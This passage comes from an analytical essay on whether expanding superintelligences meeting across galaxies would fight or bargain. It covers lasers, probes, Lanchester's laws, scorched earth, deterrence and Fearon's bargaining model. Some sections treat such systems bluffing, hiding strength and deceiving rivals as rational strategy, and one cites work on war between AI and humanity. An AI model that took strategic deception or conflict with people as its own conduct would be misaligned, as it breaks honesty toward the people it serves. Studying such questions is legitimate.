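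He gives small self-replicating probes a better chance. Once bombardment has opened gaps in the defender's sensor network, a few probes might slip in, settle in the wreckage and multiply. They could then guide incoming projectiles and build lasers, which would fire on targets hundreds or thousands of light-years away instead of millions. Millidge compares the result to an infection. The defender would have to track every suspicious object in its galaxy, even under fire, and destroy each foothold before it grows.

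An energy advantage does less to protect the defender against self-replicating probes. Launching a trillion of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a month. If the defender stops all but one in a billion, a thousand still get through, and each can in principle grow into a fleet. Whether any would succeed depends on how well the defender can police a galaxy already filled with its own machines. Millidge calls this relatively easy in peacetime and says it must be kept up during bombardment. The largest gap in the case for defence is that he does not estimate how many probes would get past, and nobody else seems to have done so.

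### Millidge's conclusion

The combined attack would open with lasers hitting every fixed target at once, while waves of projectiles arrived to hit the moving ones. To arrive with the beams, projectiles travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would have to leave 278,000 years earlier, so a defender that noticed the launches would still lose its fixed targets but would not be surprised. The attacker would not see the results of its first laser shots until 5 million years after firing them, and until then could only keep shooting at targets it might already have destroyed.

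Millidge concludes that war between prepared galaxies is "fairly strongly defense dominant". The attacker could do great damage but would be extremely unlikely to wipe out the defender. The fighting would last millions or even billions of years and leave both sides permanently poorer. He expects most galaxies to stay with whoever settled them.

He allows for exceptions. An attacker might want to destroy the other side for its own sake, whatever resources that took. A first strike could defeat a young or careless civilisation, with its industry still gathered around stars, using a small fraction of the resources usually needed. Short wars may also occur early in a galaxy's history, when two colonisers reach it at about the same time.

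A war on this scale would be visible across much of the universe, and Millidge notes that others might intervene. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, formally models this risk and finds that no argument for striking first holds if there is an even chance that an unseen third party will act, unless the attacker knows that all its other options are fatal. The model concerns agents that want to survive for as long as possible, whereas a paperclip maximiser would want to survive only as a means to make more paperclips.

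### How distance changes the balance

Millidge concedes that defence has a much smaller edge between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy. Beams are more dangerous when the aiming information is years old instead of millions of years old, and projectiles arrive with less notice and more clutter to hide in. The formulas already used show how large the change is:

| Distance between the sides | Age of aiming information when a laser hits | Distance a target drifts after changing speed by 30 m/s | Spot radius for a 1,000 km aperture | Notice of a projectile at 90% of light speed, seen at launch |
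|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years | 8 years | 7.6 million km | 46 km | 5 months |
| 10,000 light-years | 20,000 years | 130 AU | 115,000 km | 1,100 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | half a light-year | 29 million km | 278,000 years |
| 100 million light-years | 200 million years | 20 light-years | 1.2 billion km | 11 million years |

Between neighbouring stars, a laser with the output of a single star could take about four hours to sweep the whole disc where the habitat might be, again vaporising a metre of rock wherever it passed. At Andromeda's distance, the same sweep took the output of 260 million stars for eight months. The habitat can still escape by moving faster, but it has to change course every few years instead of every 5 million years.

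Sandberg reached a similar view in an interview, where he also discussed smaller scales. Lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous in Earth orbit because everything is close together, whereas someone on Mars has months to get out of the way of a missile from Earth. Distance favours the defender in that case, but better engines shorten the journey, so he does not expect the defender's advantage to grow steadily from planets to stars to galaxies. He thinks the universe is very defence-dominant at the largest scale, because the expansion of space eventually carries regions out of reach of one another. War therefore looks unlikely to him on some scales but not on others, and he calls the details "very unclear".

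For A and B, the balance therefore depends on where their territories meet. Millidge's case applies if each side holds whole galaxies and the border runs through the empty space between them, but not if the border runs through a galaxy.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Few people have estimated how likely offence or defence is to dominate in space. One commenter, replying to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition with values that favour only growth, thought it about 80 per cent likely that space combat is defence-dominant in most respects, because whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small share of them. A commenter in another discussion put the chance of offence dominance at less than 50 per cent, because targets can move unpredictably to avoid being hit. Both are personal estimates based on the same few arguments,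 so their agreement is little extra evidence.

The most common reason for doubt is that the weapons are so familiar. Millidge and Wiblin assume a civilisation with nothing left to invent, but the weapons they consider are lasers, bullets and ships. One online critic compared this to the early belief that aircraft would be boats in the sky. Millidge leaves out diplomacy, hacking, attempts to change the enemy's goals, and forms of war not yet invented, though he expects hacking to favour the defender in the long run because cryptography does.

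An unknown weapon that travels no faster than light and has to be aimed will become less effective with distance, just as a laser does. Weapons that spread by themselves are more dangerous because they need no aiming. Examples include self-replicating probes and vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state inside a bubble that grows at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. *Destroying the universe*, an essay by a writer with a background in the physics, gives about a 90 per cent chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way, but only about a 25 per cent chance that even a galactic civilisation could set off the decay. The energy needed might be less than a kilojoule, but a very large number of Higgs particles would have to be arranged in a precise pattern, and known physics seems to offer no way to do this.

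No defence would stop such a bubble, which would also destroy everything the attacker had, including, before long, its own galaxy. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent estimate treats vacuum decay as a separate problem because defence dominance concerns whether others can take resources while using few of their own, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. A side that wants steel would have no use for vacuum decay except as a threat.

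### Unequal sides

The anonymous critique objects to Millidge's whole approach because he assumes two equal galaxies, finds a stalemate and calls it defence dominance, when civilisations that arose independently would almost never be equal. A reader of Wiblin's presentation similarly asked whether a side with a billion years' head start couldn't simply send more of everything.

The objection is partly right. Assuming equal sides does not determine how many resources attack takes compared with defence, which depends on aiming, warning time and the resources needed for deflection, but it does determine who wins at a given ratio. If attack takes ten times the resources of defence, equal neighbours are safe from each other, but a side with twenty times its neighbour's resources can conquer it. Hanson and colleagues' estimates of final territory allow for neighbours that differ in size by a factor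 of 300. The larger side could not use its full advantage at the border, since most of its galaxies are too far away to send anything in time, but it could build up forces there for a very long time.

Millidge does not calculate the ratio. The corrected physics supports a very high ratio for shooting at dispersed habitats from another galaxy, and a ratio of ten thousand or more for single projectiles that the defender sees coming. It gives no figure for a sustained campaign of saturation and infiltration. A prepared galaxy is therefore very hard to destroy from outside. It is probably also hard to take, but that depends on policing that nobody has worked out in detail.

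Preparation also takes time. The defender in Millidge's scenario has already dismantled its stars, scattered its industry and surrounded its galaxy with sentinels. But when two fronts first meet, the galaxies along the border are those each side reached most recently, and the machines there may have had only a few thousand years to prepare.

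## Fighting at the border and what the winner gains

When machines from the two sides first meet at the border, both groups have only recently arrived and are still multiplying. They may share a galaxy or even a planetary system, so they would fight at ranges where distance protects a defender very little. The side with more machines, better machines or a faster way of making new ones would win.

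### Attrition and replication

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of attrition during the First World War. In one of them, every machine can fire at any enemy within range, so each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Here A and B are the numbers of machines on the two sides, and k is the number of enemies that one machine destroys per unit of time. A² − B² therefore stays constant during the fight, which is why the model is called the square law. If 120 machines fight 100 identical machines, the larger group destroys all 100 and has √(120² − 100²), or about 66, survivors, so it loses about 54.

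Lanchester's other model, the linear law, applies when a machine can fight only the enemy next to it, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. Equal machines then destroy each other one for one, so A − B stays constant and the larger group finishes with only 20 survivors.

Numbers count for more under the square law, where each of the 100 machines would have to be 44 per cent more effective to fight the 120 to a draw, compared with 20 per cent under the linear law. If the 100 arrive as two groups of 50, one after the other, the larger side ends the fight under the square law with about 97 survivors instead of 66, while under the linear law it still has 20. An invader whose ships arrive a few at a time over centuries would therefore suffer badly if the defender could concentrate its fire.

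The square law fits machines that shoot at one another across open space. The linear law fits better when machines take each other apart on contact or hunt each other through rubble. When swarms are very dense, even the linear law may overstate the value of numbers, because only the machines on the surface where the swarms touch can fight at any one time.

Both laws leave out replication, so they fit only battles too short for either side to replace its losses. Suppose both swarms replicate using local matter and grow at the same exponential rate while they fight under the square law. Growth multiplies both populations by the same factor, so the same side wins after the same length of time, but with more survivors than it would have had without growth. A difference in growth rates can change the winner. If one side's growth rate is 10 per cent higher, it doubles eleven times while the slower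 side doubles ten times, so the ratio of its numbers to the slower side's doubles over that period. After the slower side has doubled fifty times, the ratio has grown by a factor of 32.

Exponential growth lasts only as long as there is unclaimed matter nearby. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicators would use up a planet the size of Mercury in about 83 doublings. If one side copies itself 10% faster but arrives after the other has doubled eight times, it would catch up only after the slower side had doubled another 80 times, and the planet's matter would run out before then. Two technologically mature sides should copy themselves at nearly the same rate, so the side that reaches a planet first will usually have the larger swarm there.

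Once the loose matter is gone, a swarm can grow only by consuming wreckage or enemy machines. Biologists model predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which predators multiply by eating prey and die off when prey becomes scarce. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) applies these equations to self-replicating probes moving through a network of stars. It tests the idea that copying errors turn some probes into predators, which then consume so many of the others that we see none. It finds that large numbers of prey probes can survive throughout the galaxy. This is only weak evidence that A's and B's machines would coexist, because a predator that depends on its prey starves after eating too much of it, whereas A's machines could go back to mining rock after destroying the last of B's.

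Applying these models to superintelligent swarms is only illustrative, since nobody has tested them on self-replicating machines. Even for human armies, attempts to fit Lanchester's laws to real battles have had mixed results.

### Whether conquest pays

Winning a region is worthwhile only if the region is worth more than what the winner loses in the fight. Wiblin argues that a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded its neighbours, because attacking takes far more resources than defending. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of AI, gave a reason to doubt this in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

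Shulman accepts that the physics seems to favour the defender, since an attacker can hardly send as much military material as the defender already has there. But he asks how much of a region's energy the defender can use at once. A star releases its vast energy over billions of years, and hydrogen is extremely hard to fuse anywhere else, so the defender can fight only with the star's current output and whatever energy it has saved, while a conqueror gets all the output still to come.

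Suppose an attack uses a thousand years of a star's output, and the winner then holds the star for a billion years. The winner gets back a million times what it used. Even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the attacker would on average get back ten times what it used. The example of A and B assumed that each side loses 15 units by fighting over a region worth 100. With Shulman's figures, the attacker would lose a ten-thousandth of a unit.

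A defender can reduce this return by saving. A tenth of its star's output, saved for a million years, gives it 100,000 years' worth to fight with. Conquest would still be worthwhile if attack took a thousand times the resources of defence, because the attacker would use 100 million years of output to gain a billion years' worth. At a ratio of ten thousand, the attacker would only break even.

An attacker with a single star would need a billion years to collect that much energy, but a galaxy with a hundred billion stars gives off the same amount in less than four days. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest in the case he describes, where a large power surrounds a small neighbour within easy reach. It is much weaker between two galaxies of equal size, because the attacker would have to overcome a defender that could have saved as much energy as it had.

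The argument also assumes that the attacker is patient. A side that discounts the future by even a thousandth of a per cent a year would not attack from another galaxy, because discounting over a flight of 2.8 million years would shrink the value of the prize about a trillionfold. A paperclip maximiser that doesn't care when its paperclips exist has no such reason to hold back.

The analysis behind Wiblin's claim reaches the opposite conclusion partly because it assumes the defender has already taken its stars apart and stored the hydrogen in billions of moving habitats. Shulman assumes the defender's energy is still in its stars. If the habitats can fuse hydrogen efficiently, the defender no longer has to wait for stars to release their energy, and the attacker faces most of the galaxy's energy at once. Whether conquest is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how fast anyone can get energy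 out of a star.

### Scorched earth

Shulman himself gives a second reason why speed matters. If the defender can use up its resources before the attacker captures them, for instance by putting its stars into black holes and extracting most of the usable energy, the attacker expends a great deal and gains very little. The defender can also use that energy to fight back. Sandberg likewise lists scorched earth among the things that would stop a war in space.

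In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg describes the most powerful known method of extracting energy from matter. Matter falling towards a black hole forms a disc, which friction heats until it shines. If the black hole is spinning rapidly, this can release almost 40 per cent of the matter's mass as energy, far more than fusion can. A star like the Sun would yield as much energy as it would emit in about six trillion years at its present rate, so the method increases what the winner can gain but also makes it easier to destroy.

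Feeding matter to black holes is slow by military standards, however. If the disc around a hole shines too brightly, the pressure of its light pushes the incoming gas away. At this threshold, the Eddington limit, a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun takes about 18 million years to consume one Sun. A defender in the Milky Way that saw projectiles leave Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed would have 278,000 years before they arrived, enough for each such hole to burn about 1.5 per cent of a star. The defender could feed the holes faster, but would waste more of the energy. It could also throw matter straight in and collect almost no energy, which would keep the matter from the attacker but supply no weapons. To burn most of a galaxy efficiently, the defender would have to start long before it knew that anyone was coming.

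A paperclip maximiser might use up its energy anyway, since it wants to make paperclips. But a conqueror that wanted staples could melt down the steel paperclips. A full scorched-earth strategy therefore means getting rid of the matter as well as the energy. A maximiser would destroy its own paperclips only if it expected to lose them or gained something by threatening to.

Shulman thinks the burden of interstellar attack is real, but he doesn't claim to know whether, on balance, it makes every star or galaxy too strong to be worth attacking, even over millions of years.

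### Retaliation

An attacker must also consider how the victim could retaliate. Sandberg's list of things that would prevent war also includes flat borders and nearly equal technology. The shape of the border determines how much territory each side has close to the fighting. At a flat border, the two sides have equal volumes within any given distance of the fighting. If one side's territory is a ball surrounded by the other's, the outer side has 2.2 times as much space to draw on within one ball radius of any point on the border. A side that started late, and whose border curves around it, is therefore at a disadvantage even if its machines are just as good.

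Sandberg also claims that mutually assured destruction, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return, does not work at large enough scales. One reason is that retaliation falls mostly on the galaxies nearest the border. A side with a million galaxies could lose a hundred and keep 99.99 per cent of its territory, and its most distant colonies might not hear of the war for hundreds of millions of years.

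He extends the point to vacuum decay, the bubble that destroys everything it reaches, calling it "only a local problem" because the expansion of space carries distant regions out of its path. That is true of the universe as a whole, but a bubble starting today could eventually reach about 16.7 billion light-years, while the territories that Hanson and colleagues estimate are at most a few billion light-years across. If anyone could set off vacuum decay, it would threaten to destroy both sides completely.

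Korhonen is more optimistic about deterrence. In *MAD with Aliens?*, he considers a civilisation that might destroy another merely because it could become dangerous, and argues that the attacker would have to succeed at four things to escape punishment. It must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently remove the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no third party willing to strike it. The chance of punishment is

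P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each still faces an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment, and at 90 per cent the chance rises to 34 per cent. Korhonen puts particular weight on survivors. He says that a population of 5,000, growing by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate the Earth in a little over 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400, but either period is very short compared with how long an attacker would want to be safe. Deterrence may also be less prone to accidents than it was in the Cold War, because weapons that take decades or centuries to arrive don't have to be ready to launch within minutes.

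Korhonen's conclusion does not carry over easily to A and B. He largely sets aside civilisations that expand exponentially and strip star systems as they go, since we see no sign of them in our galaxy. He assumes that an advanced civilisation has ample resources at home and so would attack mainly out of fear. But A and B always want more matter, and either could gain from a war by capturing a few galaxies, without exterminating the other.

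By analogy with nuclear strategy, Korhonen suggests that threatening to destroy 1 to 10 per cent of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it. For an attacker with 100,000 galaxies, the bottom of Hanson and colleagues' range, that would be 1,000 to 10,000 galaxies. A defender that can barely damage one prepared galaxy could not credibly threaten to destroy that many. The best way to deter a superintelligence of this size is probably to make the disputed region hard to take and not worth having.

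### The argument for striking first

Hobbes wrote that people attack for gain, for safety and for reputation, and *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses these three causes to introduce the modern theory. Shulman's calculation is about gain. The best-known argument for war between civilisations is about safety, and takes its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. Each civilisation wants to survive and cannot be sure what another intends. A civilisation that looks harmless now may be dangerous by the time anyone can check. The safest course is therefore to destroy any other civilisation as soon as it is detected, and to stay hidden, since everyone else has the same reason to attack.

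The argument needs a strike that can remove the danger, and A and B are too large for that. By the time their fronts touch, each has machines in a great many galaxies, most of them too far away to hit for a very long time. A first strike would leave the enemy alive and confirm that it has something to fear. Hiding is no longer possible either. The dark forest argument has more force against a young expansion that still occupies one planetary system, but light from such an expansion usually arrives long after it has outgrown that stage. (A fear that the other side will grow stronger can still lead to war between large powers, for reasons that belong to bargaining theory.)

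In *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster on probes that lie in wait for young civilisations, Sandberg and Armstrong considered whether a general policy of killing newcomers would last. Robin Hanson gave two reasons to doubt that it would in *Berserker Breakout*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. First, killing a newcomer benefits every hunter, but only the one that does it uses resources and risks revealing its position, so each would prefer to leave the job to another. Second, hunters must reproduce to replace worn-out machines. If reproducing revealed their positions, they would gradually die out, but if it did not, a species could quietly multiply and then reproduce in a burst too rapid for the others to contain.

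One reader objected that hunters could send self-replicating killers that nobody could trace back to them, which weakens the first reason but not the second. Hanson did not rule out a lasting equilibrium of hunters, and wanted someone to look for one in computer simulations. Any hunters have already failed to stop A and B, since both have grown large enough to meet.

### Third parties

Korhonen argues that an unprovoked attack shows any other civilisation watching that the attacker is dangerous, and that some of these witnesses may strike the attacker before it turns on them. The attacker cannot rule this out, since it may not have found them all. He adds that the most likely witnesses are colonies or relatives of the two sides, which are probably in contact with one another.

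Dam examined how far such uncertainty weakens the case for a first strike. Of the sixteen earlier treatments he surveyed, ten assume that everyone who could act is already known. In one of his examples, an agent finds a neighbour that is certain to attack it in every later round. Over three rounds, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 rounds if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing, so it should strike if nobody else is involved. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, as long as it puts the chance that an unseen party will act at 44.5 per cent or less. Above that threshold, some beliefs about what the unseen party would do favour another course. If the game lasts for two hundred rounds after the first, the threshold falls to 3.9 per cent.

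These thresholds weaken the case for striking less than they may seem to. The beliefs that overturn that case include strangers who behave very conveniently for the argument against striking, attacking an agent that strikes and helping one that doesn't. Dam also shows that third parties can make a strike safer. Suppose that striking reveals an agent to a weak attacker, which attacks it at once. The agent is then slightly less likely to still be there when a stronger attacker strikes, so the stronger attacker may expect to gain more by using its only attack elsewhere. In Dam's example, this raises the striking agent's expected survival from 1.97 rounds out of seven to 4.87, although the agent threatens neither attacker. An agent cannot tell whether witnesses are a reason for restraint without some idea of who else is out there and what they want.

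Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is much more confident. He expects the galaxy to be held by a dense network of cooperative planetary civilisations, which survive by defending one another against hostile outsiders. They would need no standing forces, since they could build weapons once a threat appeared. Borisenko counts self-replicating probes as hostile and writes that the network will destroy them. On this account, both A and B would be targets as soon as they began to expand.

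He does not model that fight, and relies on Korhonen for the advantage of collective defence. But Korhonen warns that allies would be too far apart to help one another in time against a surprise attack. The network could also have much less energy than its opponent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a hundred billion similar planets would together receive about as much as 45 Suns give off. A superintelligence with Dyson swarms around a few thousand stars would have far more. The network might stop an expansion in its first decades if a member were close enough to notice, or it could build its own Dyson swarms, though Borisenko doubts that these are possible. It could do little about a front arriving from another galaxy with the resources of millions of stars. Hanson's objection to the hunters applies here too, because each member would benefit if the others did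 the fighting.

The third party best placed to intervene between A and B is a neighbour of similar size. Where three territories meet, a third superintelligence, C, would have machines as close to the fighting as A and B do, and would see it almost as soon. Even if C had no objection to the war, it could wait for A and B to exhaust their local reserves on each other, then take galaxies from both while they were easy to capture. This gives A and B a reason to keep forces back from any fight near the meeting point. Along the rest of the border, C might be hundreds of millions of light-years away, too far to affect anything until the fighting was over.

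## Why a deal beats war, and how hidden strength can prevent it

A neighbour waiting to take galaxies from an exhausted winner adds to what A and B could lose by fighting, which gives them another reason to settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), a political science paper, gives the standard account of why rational opponents sometimes fight anyway. The paper is about states, but its model applies to any two sides with something to divide and a way of fighting over it that harms them both.

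### The bargaining range

In the running example, the disputed region is worth 100 units, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. A side's war payoff is what it expects to end up with if it fights, after the costs:

A's war payoff = 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45

B's war payoff = 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

A prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 45 units to war. B prefers any that gives it more than 25, which leaves A less than 75. Both sides therefore do better than they would by fighting if A gets between 45 and 75 units. This bargaining range is 30 units wide because the two sides would lose a total of 30 units in a war.

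For the general case, measure everything as a share of the region. If p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war is

p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

A's chance of winning moves the range up or down but does not change its width, unless the range reaches a limit. If A's chance were 0.9, the range would run from 75 to 100, where it is cut off because A cannot get more than the whole region. If A is stronger, it can expect a larger share, but it has no more reason to fight.

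Under the formula, a deal would still be better for both sides even if, as Shulman argues, conquest could bring gains a million times larger than its losses. Suppose each side lost only a ten-thousandth of a unit by fighting. The bargaining range would be extremely narrow, but any division inside it would be better for both than a very profitable war. Fearon considers it a common mistake to think that a war makes sense once each side expects to gain more than it loses. An explanation of a war between rational opponents has to show why they failed to reach a deal that would have given both of them more.

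The result rests on a few assumptions. Fighting must destroy something each side values. Both sides must know that there is a true probability that A would win, even if they estimate it differently. The region must be divisible. Neither side may have a taste for gambling, such as preferring a 60 per cent chance of everything to a certain 60 per cent share. A simple paperclip maximiser meets this last condition because it values every paperclip equally.

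A system could have a different goal, for which a region twice as large is worth four times as much. If both sides had such goals, and each would still lose 15 per cent of the value of the whole region by fighting, A would insist on at least 67 per cent of the territory and B on at least 50, so no border could satisfy both. They could still avoid war by drawing lots for the entire region, with a 60 per cent chance for A, because that gives each side the same odds as war without the losses from fighting.

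### What could stop two rational sides

Fearon sets aside wars that irrational leaders start and wars that suit leaders because other people suffer the harm, which leaves three explanations. Neither kind of war he sets aside fits a superintelligence whose whole swarm serves one goal, though a swarm with factions could start the second kind.

One reason bargaining can fail is private information, meaning that one side knows facts about strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them. Another is that the sides cannot bind themselves to a deal. Both may prefer a certain border to war, yet one may expect to gain later by breaking the agreement, for example because it is growing stronger.

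The last explanation is that the disputed thing cannot be divided, but Fearon doubts that this is often the real cause. His example is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but domestic politics made the idea unthinkable. Opponents can also compensate each other with money or with concessions on another matter, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a form of commitment problem. Both sides would be better off with a lottery that had the same odds as the war, but the loser might not accept the result.

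Indivisibility matters even less between A and B. A galaxy contains billions of stars, and the two sides can divide matter almost down to the atom. The black hole at a galaxy's centre is a single object, but the side that doesn't get it can take extra stars instead.

### A case of hidden strength

Now suppose that A's chance of winning is either 0.6 (weak A) or 0.9 (strong A), and only A knows which. Weak A has a war payoff of 45, as before, and strong A has one of 75. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war. A accepts an offer that exactly matches its war payoff.

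The only offers that make sense are 75, which either kind of A will accept, and 45, which only weak A will accept. An offer in between would give weak A more than it needs, and strong A would still reject it.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average if weak A is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | A accepts, B keeps 25 | A accepts, B keeps 25 | 25 |
| 45 | A accepts, B keeps 55 | War, B ends with −5 | 37 |

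If q is the probability that A is weak, the low offer brings B an average of 55q − 5(1 − q). This is more than the safe 25 when q is above one half. If q is 70 per cent, B makes the low offer, and war follows 30 per cent of the time.

B acts reasonably in this example, taking a gamble that is good on average but sometimes leads to war. When war happens, both sides get less than they would have from a peaceful division of 80 for strong A and 20 for B. If B could learn A's strength before making its offer, its average result would rise from 37 to 46, so it should be willing to give up as much as 9 units for reliable information about A's forces.

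B has more reason to gamble on the lower offer when war would bring smaller losses. If each side lost only 5 units by fighting, B would do best to make the lower offer whenever it thought A was more than 25 per cent likely to be weak. If each side lost 45, B would have to be more than 75 per cent sure. A border where an attack would bring ruinous losses therefore makes each side more careful about testing the other, and also gives them more possible deals to choose from.

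B could not avoid the danger by offering 45 first and raising the offer to 75 if A refused. Weak A would expect the higher offer and refuse 45 too, so B could not tell from a refusal whether A was weak or strong.

Fearon proves a general version of this. Under broad conditions, a side that is unsure how willing its opponent is to fight, and is not too afraid of war itself, will do best with a demand that carries some risk of war. Even two sides that agree on the odds of winning can fight if one misjudges how much the other minds the losses from war.

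Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. In the example, if B could tell in advance which disputes would end in war, it would make a better offer in those and avoid war.

Two superintelligences from distant galaxies would be very uncertain about each other, because each would see the other's home only as it was hundreds of millions of years earlier and could not tell how much the other had sent towards the border.

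Differences in design may make it even harder for two superintelligences to assess each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He expects information failures to be especially likely between them, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. A superintelligence should be much better than people at measuring and interpreting AI systems, but its opponent would be equally capable and built in another galaxy for another purpose.

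### Why A cannot just announce its strength

Disagreement about the odds can leave no bargaining range. If A thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, A will not settle for less than 75 units or B for less than 45, and there are only 100 to share. In general, with costs measured as shares of the region, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 1 + c_A + c_B, which is 1.3 in the example.

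Fearon argues that rational opponents should not stay in this position. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that two rational agents with the same information will assign the same probabilities. If A and B disagree about who would win, each must know something that the other doesn't. Each should realise that this makes its own estimate unreliable, and both could gain by pooling what they know. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a war, because something must also stop the two sides from sharing their information.

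Each side also wants a good deal, so neither can simply trust what the other says about its strength. Weak A gets 45 units if B knows it is weak and 75 if B thinks it is strong, so it has good reason to claim to be strong. Strong A truthfully makes the same claim. B cannot tell the two claims apart, so it ignores both. In Fearon's model, adding a free announcement before the bargaining does not change the risk of war, except in some equilibria where the side making the demand chooses at random.

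He finds this in the crisis that led to the First World War. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect because Russia would have given them whether or not it meant to fight.

A signal is believable only if a weaker side would not want to send it. In the example, weak A would have to lose more by sending the signal than the 30 units it gains from a successful bluff. Moving forces up to the border might qualify if it created a real danger of war, since strong A has less to fear from a war. So A can sometimes prove its strength only by risking the war that both sides want to avoid. A side may even start a fight to show its strength.

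Sometimes a side would rather hide its strength than exaggerate it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew far more than the Russians about how its own army had improved. If Russian leaders had known what Japan knew, they might have made the concessions it was asking for. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its troops were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

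A side may also mislead to protect its reputation. If it concedes territory easily, its other neighbours may conclude that it dislikes fighting, and some may then make demands of their own. Fearon suggests that this can lead a state to fight a war that would not otherwise be worth fighting. For A and B, the motive is strongest where a third territory borders theirs.

### Proof, and why it can fail

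Superintelligences might be able to prove their strength instead of just claiming it. Suppose that A can do this without losing anything by it, perhaps by letting B's machines inspect its forces. Economic research on "unraveling" suggests that everyone would then reveal everything.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and B considers each equally likely. A side that proves its strength gets a share equal to its chance of winning. At first, B treats a silent A as average and offers it 75. If A's chance is 0.8 or 0.9, it does better to prove it and collect 80 or 90. B then realises that a silent A must have a chance of 0.6 or 0.7, and lowers its offer to 65. An A with a chance of 0.7 now does better to prove it too, because it gets 70. Only an A with a chance of 0.6 stays silent, so B learns A's exact chance of winning without forcing A to reveal it.

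The argument works only if A gains something from being recognised as strong. In the earlier example, where B offers strong A exactly its war payoff, strong A gets 75 whether it proves its strength or fights. It would have a reason to prove its strength only if B offered more than 75.

Unraveling can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the offer. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists earlier results in which information stays hidden because disclosing it uses resources, or because nobody knows whether a silent player could have proved anything. It also gives an example in which war occurs even though proof is certain and uses no resources.

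In their example, a country has an army that is either weak or strong, and a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Its opponent knows neither the army's strength nor the spot's location. The opponent could launch a sneak attack on one of the two places whether or not there is a war, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it does not try. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the vulnerable spot, so a strong country refuses inspection. If the opponent thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer, and a strong country fights rather than accept it.

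Suppose strong A has such a weakness, and an attack on it would leave A 20 units worse off. If A opens itself to inspection, B learns that A is strong and offers 75 units. B then attacks the weak spot, leaving A with 55. If A refuses inspection, it goes to war and expects to end up with 75.

A real swarm would probably find it hard to reveal its strength without also revealing its vulnerabilities. If a defender listed its hidden reserves, for example, the enemy would learn what to look for and where. Secret weapons raise the same problem. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of a flaw in the enemy's software, which becomes useless once the enemy learns about it. Another asked how anyone could convince a sceptic that atomic bombs work without explaining how to build them, if nobody had ever exploded one.

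A demonstration of strength may also fail to convince. If B thinks A is very unlikely to be strong, and A then performs impressively in a small test, B may conclude that A used its best machines in the test and could not do as well in a large war. Demonstrations use up resources too, so a side that has to choose between a force it can demonstrate and a larger one it can't may prefer the larger one.

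If A could reveal its overall strength and keep everything else secret, unraveling would work again, at least when strength can be ranked on a single scale. If A can't keep the rest secret, it needs some assurance about what B will do with the information.

### Disclosure on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how such an assurance could work. Each side hands its decisions to a "commitment device" that can read the other side's device before acting. A's device reveals A's private information only if B's device will reveal B's in return and then keep to the agreed outcome. Otherwise, A's device reveals nothing and takes the action that punishes B most.

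In the example, strong A would let B inspect it only if B had already bound itself to give A a share in line with A's strength and not to exploit the weak spot. B cannot take the information and then attack, because A would never have disclosed it to a device that allowed this.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could expect if the other were punishing it, including efficient (Pareto optimal) outcomes. In earlier work, commitment devices without verified disclosure could support only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its type. That restriction rules out efficient outcomes in some kinds of bargaining. It does not apply here, because a side can withhold its information but cannot disclose anything false.

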